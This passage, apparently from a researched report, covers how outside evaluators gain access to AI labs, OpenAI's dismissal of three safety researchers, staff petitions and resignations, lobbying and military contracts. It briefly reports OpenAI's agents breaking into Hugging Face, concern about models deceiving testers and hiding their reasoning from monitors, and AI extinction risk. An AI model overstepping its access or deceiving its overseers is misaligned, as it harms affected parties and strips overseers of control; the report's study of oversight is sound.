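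OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said that the assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Narrow questions also suit small teams. For the Hugging Face inquiry, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days at OpenAI and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) presents this as a weakness of the inquiry, and it is, but without more time and people, broader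 access would only have given the team more material that it couldn't read.

### Using what employees say

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo may publish information from its conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

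Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the records, it can publish the fact. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI, which may confirm the story, correct it (the engineer may not have known that another system was running) or decline to attest.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since staff can pass on rumours. Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's board included second-hand claims that he hadn't checked. But a request for attestation reveals that somebody talked. If OpenAI approved ten people for the project and only three of them work on monitoring, its managers could easily guess who had talked. An engineer who foresees this may stick to what is already in the documents. She also can't count on whistleblower law, because California's SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people she may report to.

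The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic invited all its staff to talk to METR, so there is no short list of approved employees from which to guess a source.

### Redaction and delay

Anthropic agreed in advance on narrow categories of information that it may redact, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. OpenAI may remove the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not just because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gap affects readers' ability to judge the conclusion. METR also tested OpenAI's internal safety systems in a three-week pilot, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. When the results came out in October, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

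Transluce accepted a stricter limit, under which it can't publish a finding that an internal-only model deceives its testers. But its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors will get information about the company that its executives haven't filtered. Transluce also plans to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can learn something from a long list of refusals even without knowing what OpenAI withheld.

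OpenAI can ask safety assessors to delay publication. Its September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security hole, and Project Zero gives software makers 90 days for the same reason. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that the company has underestimated a risk, since customers and regulators may want to know before the next release. A fixed deadline would stop the company from using delays to block publication.

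Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, whereas a lab chooses its evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of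 what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor.

Other arrangements reduce the evaluators' dependence on the labs. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for METR to refuse a lab's terms. Goodfire's independence is less clear. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work.

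Evaluators rely on people inside the lab to explain its systems and argue for more access, whatever the agreement permits. Tomek Korbak was one of those people in the Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep chains of thought readable, and Wang was one of its co-authors. Wang co-led the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang had also signed the petition for slower AI development.

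The Wall Street Journal reconstructed what happened to them in October, in an article that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says the company authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

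OpenAI's leaders agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, which hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

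On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but agreed that a race towards models nobody can monitor would be a worry. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team thought Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. The team found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

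A week later, at about the start of October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader replied in a staff memo that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

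On 9 October the company publicly defended the dismissals, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026).

### Agreed, disputed and unexplained

Both sides agree that some of the researchers used disappearing messages on Signal, that Korbak's job included working with METR, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They disagree about how to interpret these facts.

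| | OpenAI | The researchers | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | They broke clear policies | Policies for the inquiry were changing as it went on | Which written rule they broke, and its date |
| Outside contacts | They mishandled sensitive information | They shared nothing confidential with outsiders | What the information was and who received it |
| Signal | It was unapproved, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | How much it counted, and what the other reasons were |
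| Wang's email access | The access itself was not a problem | She had asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | Why this led to dismissal |
| Motive | Loss of trust | Balesni believes that OpenAI put its near-term interests before safety | Who decided, and on what evidence |

Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. If the access itself was not the problem, the company may have objected to how she used it, but its spokeswoman didn't explain. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. They deny being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to it. METR has since hired him.

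Mowshowitz reported that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, and he thought the company's record gave people good reason to. The timing looks suspicious because the three had been among the strongest advocates of outside scrutiny. But employees who work closely with outsiders also have the most opportunities to break a rule about talking to them, so the pattern would look much the same if the accusation were true.

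The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out evaluators. The company signed with METR six weeks later, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. Balesni later wrote that auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, so even before the dismissals the company was probably planning to offer less than Altman had promised. That is evidence against OpenAI having dismissed the three to get out of the promise, but it may still have wanted to be rid of people who kept reminding it of what Altman had said.

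The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if the agreements stay the same. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is a second-hand account from someone with a grievance, but employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. He gave his account that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI couldn't stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He sent it to some of the directors after a serious security incident and received a formal warning over it. The company later accused him of leaking a document about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he had sent to three outside researchers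 for comment. He said that colleagues often shared safety ideas this way, and that he had first removed what he thought was sensitive.

He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider that a secret, because OpenAI had spoken publicly about similar dates. He also said the company had told him it was dismissing him, instead of giving him another warning, because of his security memo. A spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

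The two cases have much in common. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each sent outside researchers a document about safety, believed that removing the sensitive parts made this acceptable, and described it as normal practice. Anyone at OpenAI who had heard Aschenbrenner's story therefore had some warning that removing details might not be enough. But OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to outsiders, and Wang's case, by her account, was about an inbox.

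Aschenbrenner says he also learned what he had supposedly leaked, so outsiders can judge whether the line was a secret. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation. Mowshowitz suggests the earlier case may have influenced the later one, because the specific explanation Aschenbrenner received made OpenAI look worse. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that saying less is safer, though nobody has shown that OpenAI's did.

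### A fairer procedure

The case depends partly on whether a clear rule existed at the time, so a lab should write its rules before the evaluators arrive. The rules should list the approved apps, set how long people must keep messages, and specify what staff may never share, such as architectures. They should also cover whether a document needs approval once its author has removed the secrets. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on conversations between employees and assessors, which is a start but wouldn't necessarily help someone who wants to send a draft to a researcher who isn't an assessor.

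Each inquiry also needs a named contact who can approve a disclosure quickly and record the decision. Without one, an employee has to guess, or wait while the evaluators' few days on site run out. Balesni says he checked with his managers. A dated record of their approval would show what they allowed and protect the company if he went beyond it.

When the company suspects a leak, it has to preserve evidence before it warns anyone. It can copy work accounts at once and suspend a suspect's access on full pay, then restore access if the suspicion proves wrong. California law generally stops employers from demanding private messages, but lets them ask for those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A safety researcher's personal phone may also hold messages to her lawyer or a regulator, so an outside examiner could search only for the named contact and dates, and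 pass on nothing else. Disappearing messages make investigations harder for both sides because they remove evidence that could prove or refute the accusation.

The employer should then give the employee a written allegation stating what information she is supposed to have shared, with whom and when. If the information is too secret to put in a letter, she can read the allegation in a secure room. She needs a few days and an adviser to prepare an answer. OpenAI had a week between examining the phones and dismissing the three, enough time for Wang to produce her requests to the IT department and for Balesni to show who had authorised him. In Britain, a national code already tells employers to put the allegation in writing, hold a meeting at which the employee can reply, and offer an appeal. Tribunals can increase compensation by up to 25% when an employer unreasonably ignores the code. Most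 Californian employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as its motive is not unlawful.

Someone outside the dispute should decide. In Korbak's case that would rule out the security staff who ran the investigation and the executives who had argued with him over METR's access. METR couldn't decide either, because the suspicion concerned its contractor. An outside employment lawyer could find the facts and report to independent directors, who would need the power to overrule the chief executive. The company would be paying the lawyer, so the employee should have a say in who is hired.

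### Keeping personnel matters confidential

Companies have good reasons to say little about why they dismissed someone. A public accusation can ruin a career and may bring a defamation suit. A full explanation might identify witnesses, expose the contents of an executive's email or repeat the secret that leaked. It could also show future leakers how the company identified this one. Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, accepts that if the company had good reasons for the dismissals, it might face legal, ethical and practical difficulties in sharing them.

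Most of these reasons concern what the public hears, and none of them justifies withholding the allegation from the accused employee, who already knows whatever she is supposed to have leaked. She can also choose to waive the protection of her reputation. Once the three had told their story publicly, OpenAI could have offered to release its written reasons with their consent, after removing other people's details. If they had refused, outsiders could have learned something from that too.

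Colleagues need to know what they may share, but not the evidence against a particular person. A company could tell them, for example, that sending an outsider any document about model design now requires written approval, even if its author has removed the details, and that breaking this rule can lead to dismissal. After three dismissals in one day, staff will guess whom the notice refers to, and it may hint at what the company thinks those people did. But a notice that gives only the rule reveals less than the public statement that three people had mishandled sensitive information, and it is far more useful to an engineer who has just received a question from METR.

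## Speaking in public as an employee and as a company

Much of what lab employees want to tell the public involves no secrets, but the form they choose for saying it still affects what they risk and how seriously people take them.

| Form | What she risks | What gives it weight |
|---|---|---|
| Post under her own name | Annoyed managers, hostile strangers, an accidental leak | Her job, and colleagues who confirm what she writes |
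| Signed letter | Little if many people sign, a good deal if few do | The number and seniority of the names |
| Anonymous signature | Exposure, if the organisers lose control of the list | The total, if readers trust whoever checked the names |
| Resignation statement | Salary, unvested shares, access to colleagues and models | What she gave up, and how recently she worked there |
| Testimony to a court or legislature | Prosecution if she lies, hostile questions about her motives | The oath, and the chance to question her |

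Testimony is the rarest of these. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Unlike readers of a post, the senators could ask him what he meant. A subpoena also generally overrides a private NDA, so a former employee worried about her contract may prefer to testify under subpoena.

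### What the labs let staff post

Under Google's published code of conduct, staff should not reveal confidential information on social media or give the impression that they speak for the company, and should check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement. In a forum discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher said that, as he understood it, staff at most large companies need permission to appear on a podcast or talk to a journalist on the record, and the communications department often wants the right to edit the recording. He thought that a provocative tweet matters much less, that someone who embarrassed the company once would probably lose permission to make such appearances, and that someone who kept appearing on prominent podcasts against instructions might lose their job.

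OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to judge by what they let their staff say in public. One OpenAI researcher posts constantly as "roon", whom colleagues and rivals treat as a public figure. Anthropic's staff have published frightening estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone, sometimes adding that they speak only for themselves. This fits the bargain Joshua Achiam described in 2024, under which OpenAI's staff could voice their worries as long as they never leaked. California law also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which the state's courts have interpreted to include advocating a cause.

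The DeepMind researcher's critic in that discussion thought that if researchers may go on podcasts only while they avoid calling the race between labs insane, listeners will be misled into thinking that the scientists have things under control. The researcher granted that people might draw wrong conclusions from his interviews, but he thought this was normal for anyone who represents a large company, and worth it for his influence inside the company.

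Employees may be afraid to speak publicly even when the rules are loose. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about doing so, which was worse at OpenAI. In hindsight, he often could not identify anything specific he should have feared, and for a while he was afraid of being fired from a job he was roughly indifferent about leaving. He now suggests looking for things to say that a company could not punish without plainly acting unjustly, because the punishment would then help the critic's case. This advice is easier to follow for people with savings and a secure visa.

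### Why people sign together

People who are afraid to speak alone may speak in a group, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much this can depend on one person. In his model, everyone has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. His example was a riot, but the model also applies to an open letter. Suppose a company has 100 employees, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first, then the employee with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have signed.

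If one threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first employee still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the letter ends with one name. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. The two workforces are almost identical, yet a manager counting signatures would conclude that the first was in unanimous revolt and that the second had only one malcontent.

Let *F*(*s*) be the number of employees whose threshold is *s* or less. The number of signatures goes from 0 to *F*(0), then to *F*(*F*(0)), and so on, until it reaches an *s* for which *F*(*s*) = *s*. In the first company, *F*(*s*) is one more than *s* until everyone has signed. In the second, *F*(1) = 1, so signing stops after one signature.

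But *F*(100) is still 100 in the second company. If all the names appeared at once, each person would see 99 others and nobody would want to withdraw. Conditional signatures can reach this outcome when signing one by one can't. Suppose employees send their names privately to an organiser, who promises to publish nothing until she has 50. Each signatory will then appear beside at least 49 others, which is enough for the 50 people with thresholds of 49 or less. Once their names are public, the person with a threshold of 50 signs, and the rest follow. The organiser has to be trustworthy, because a leak at 30 names would expose 30 people who had agreed to be named only in a group of at least 50.

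Anonymous signatures help less reliably. Suppose that in the second company the two people with thresholds of 2 would sign anonymously after seeing one name. If their colleagues count an anonymous signature the same as a named one, the letter now has three signatures, so the person with a threshold of 3 signs and everyone else follows. If colleagues count an anonymous signature as half a named one, the three signatures count as only two, and no one else signs.

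In practice, people's thresholds for signing also depend on who has signed and what the letter asks for. A chief scientist's name may reassure a junior engineer more than the names of 50 of her peers.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

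Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic circulated the petition, according to Business Report. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Employees who signed were therefore not defying their employers, and the petition is better evidence of what lab staff believe than of their willingness to dissent.

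Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of publication, comparing signatures with each company's number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The Google row slightly overstates DeepMind's share, because some signatories work elsewhere in Google. Another 62 people from Meta had signed, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories were unusually senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders.

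The saved copy has 1,134 signatures, about six in seven of the 1,324 that Willison later reported. Most signatories had therefore signed by the end of the first day, as one would expect if organisers collected most of the names before publishing. Nearly a quarter of the signatures in the saved copy, 267, were anonymous. Some anonymous signatories may have signed before they knew that their employer would approve, and others may have been more worried about strangers online or a future employer.

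Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition was "softpedaling". He argued that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of tests, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" would help against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. In Granovetter's terms, a mild text lowers everyone's threshold for signing, but outsiders can then infer less about the signatories' beliefs from the number of signatures. Among the 70 who left comments, one at Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, one at OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, and one at Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly.

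Several signatories mainly wanted to show one another that they agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who privately wants to slow down can't tell whether her rivals do too, but the petition showed that at least a thousand of them wanted the option.

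### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was among the signatories. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train models. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

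Coxon revealed no technical secrets. His most striking claim was that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express this fear privately but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. Only colleagues can check such a claim. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both still worked for Anthropic and had something to lose by agreeing with Coxon.

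Critics often dismiss such warnings as advertising that makes the product sound powerful and invites rules that protect the biggest companies. But Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, and so gained nothing from raising its valuation. He still had equity in OpenAI, but calling OpenAI irresponsible seems unlikely to increase its value.

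The word "whistleblower" in that headline goes too far. Coxon said in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He only feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners, so a regulator would have had nothing to investigate. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and quit soon afterwards, made a more practical complaint. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that AI firms should run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error.

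Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar statement on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres early in the year, so more people were ready to hear that the industry was dangerous. He also points to information cascades, in which people who see many others endorse something copy them instead of relying on their own judgement. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Leike. Confirmation from Coxon's colleagues is better evidence, at least about what people inside Anthropic think.

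Anthropic did not immediately comment (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). A spokesperson later pointed to the company's record of openness about what AI could do, good and bad, and to the protections in its models, according to the summary in ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. The statement didn't address Coxon's point about the race. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive promised to admit outside evaluators and called for slower development of the most advanced models. That came closer to answering Coxon, though the summer's security incidents had already given the chief executive reason to make both proposals.

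### Whether to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He wrote that he had spent years telling himself that the dangers were remote and that others would fix them in time, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He thought that safety work at the labs was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which he offered as an alternative and to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

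Bengio acknowledged that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. The DeepMind researcher in the forum discussion gave a fuller case for staying. He believed that his research there was useful, that he made the company safer in specific ways, and that few of the people he needed to persuade had anything to do with its media policy. He also doubted that a walkout by safety researchers would embarrass a lab for long, because much ordinary training work involves getting models to do what people want, and the company could present that to politicians as alignment. His critic thought that policymakers would take notice if every alignment researcher resigned over the race. A joint resignation raises the same problem as a joint letter, with much higher thresholds. One way to attempt it would be a private pledge to leave if enough others do.

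Another common reason for staying is that somebody less careful would take the job. The argument is stronger for safety researchers than for people like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. A less skilled replacement for Coxon would slow the company down, which is what Coxon wanted, while a less skilled safety researcher may leave the company going just as fast with weaker safeguards.

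A safety researcher can also leave a lab and continue the work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's post, which he publicly supported. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that politicians won't find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see what their newest models do. A researcher who makes this move can still use her skills and can speak more freely, but she gives up direct influence over the lab's decisions and, as METR's terms with the labs show, sees only what they agree to share.

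Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had become somewhat fatalistic, accepting the race and trying to make their own part of it safe. The case for staying is weakest for them. A researcher who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision that went differently because she was there, or a warning she could give only from inside, as Hubinger did. Otherwise she may be in Thomson's effectiveness trap, always saving her credibility for the next argument. The financial reasons for staying have also weakened for some, since Anthropic went public in November and put a market price on shares that employees had already earned. When CBS News asked Bengio what the newly rich researchers should do, he said that those who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider their work.

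### A donation and a draft law

Companies also tell the public what they believe, and their staff are often the first to notice when the company's private conduct doesn't match. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political group started in 2025 that favours light national rules for AI over state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Brockman gave his own money, but a company's president can't easily persuade people that he speaks only for himself. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group, and by the end of September 2026 he had dropped his plan to donate again.

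Anthropic got into trouble that autumn when a federal AI bill it had been privately showing to people in Washington leaked. According to Wiblin, the draft would let the government stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took the case to one federal court in Washington, DC. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the Secretary's view. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it.

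The draft would also bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, accept independent evaluation or report incidents, which would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic had endorsed California's law a year earlier. Another clause lists halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but the draft doesn't connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written states would keep the power. Wiblin suspected the omission was a drafting error.

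He acknowledged that Anthropic had one good reason for setting the bar so high. Some officials in the Trump administration were extremely hostile to the company, and could use a broad power to stop training to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. But that is an argument for sharing the power, and he proposed letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. He also thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent under the draft. Hubinger's estimate, which is spread over a decade, would presumably be even less likely to qualify.

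Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed this to communication, but Wiblin thought the disagreement was about substance. According to Wiblin, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but did not offer to let states halt training themselves.

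Lobbyists usually share early drafts in private so that companies don't have to defend clauses they may soon drop. Anthropic had less justification for this than most firms, because it had publicly supported a petition for tools to pace AI, and the draft set out in legal detail how hard one of those tools would be to use. Staff who had signed the petition had no chance to object while the text was still private, unless they were working on it. A company could avoid this by showing such drafts to its staff before sending them to officials, and by publishing a draft once a legislator agrees to sponsor it.

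### Who changed OpenAI's mind

OpenAI's researchers say their own pressure moved the company towards supporting regulation in 2026, while its spokesperson attributes the move to what the company was seeing in its technology. Curi's article, which reported both views, also includes a complaint that supports the researchers' account. A source close to the administration said the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which was no longer leading on policy. The source had no reason to flatter them, but may have wanted someone to blame for a negotiation that was going badly.

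Some evidence also supports the company's account. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its development of frontier models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. But Pachocki is a researcher, an executive and a signatory of the petition, and executives learn what a model did largely from the people who tested it, so the two explanations overlap. OpenAI's management had also helped to write the petition, so influence ran in both directions.

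Dated internal documents would help separate them. If OpenAI's policy staff had drafted their support for the Illinois and California bills before employees began to press for it, the researchers deserve less credit. The public dates don't settle this, because the break-in, the petition, Coxon's resignation and the change on the bills all fell within about ten weeks. Comparing companies would also help. Hardly anyone at xAI signed the petition, so staff pressure would look less necessary if xAI had also moved towards regulation after the summer's incidents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because xAI had not had to explain a break-in by its own agents.

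Brockman's donation is somewhat better evidence of the researchers' influence than the bills are, because test results have less to do with which campaign group an executive supports. But public anger about AI was growing before the midterm elections, and he may have decided that the group had become an embarrassment. The clearest evidence would be a decision that OpenAI's leaders stood by after seeing the alarming test results and changed only after staff objected.

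## Deciding on a contested contract

Staff influence is easier to see in military contracts than in lobbying, because each contract has written terms and a signing date. In 2018 Google gave up a military contract after its employees protested. In 2026 it signed a much broader one over their objections. That same year, OpenAI rewrote its own contract within three days, and Anthropic refused to sign and ended up in court against the US government.

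### From first talks to announcement

Some people hear of a deal before the company signs it, and some of them may object. Lawyers write limits into the contract, someone checks that the customer keeps to them, and the company announces what it has agreed to. Classified work weakens each of these steps because only people with a security clearance may see it.

| Step | An ordinary contract | A classified contract |
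|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it before signature | The teams that would do the work, and anyone the company chooses to tell | A few executives, lawyers and cleared staff |
| Who may object | Anyone who has heard, by letter or through an internal review | Those few, while everyone else argues from rumours |
| Which limits the contract contains | A list of forbidden uses | Often only the law, as the customer's own lawyers interpret it |
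| Who can check compliance | The supplier, from its records of how people use the product | The customer, on its own closed network |
| What the company announces | The customer, the purpose and the main terms | Sometimes nothing |

Compliance is the hardest problem to fix. The federal court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) describes how little Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's work with its Claude models. After handing over a finished model, the company could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either. It therefore had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to follow its list of forbidden uses.

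The other steps leave more room for openness. Secrecy rules protect military operations, but a company can list forbidden uses without revealing any operations. OpenAI, for example, has published part of its Pentagon contract. A company could show staff the proposed limits before signing and let a few cleared employees from outside the sales team send written objections to the board. If one of them later discovered a breach, she couldn't tell her uncleared colleagues. She would have to go to an official such as the Pentagon's inspector general, so the company could use the contract to ask that office to audit for forbidden uses and publish whether it found any.

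### Project Maven

Google joined the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage. Many employees heard of it only in early 2018, on internal mailing lists and then in the press. The New York Times later obtained emails in which a senior Google scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when announcing the contract. Google told critics that its software only flagged images for people to review.

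About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and several resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work.

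The protesters won less than people often remember. Google honoured the contract it had signed but did not renew it, which a company can do without breaking a promise to its customer.

### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

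That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets a government customer use a model for any legal purpose, not only those the supplier allows. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (the administration calls it the Department of War), ordered officials to put the term into every contract for AI services.

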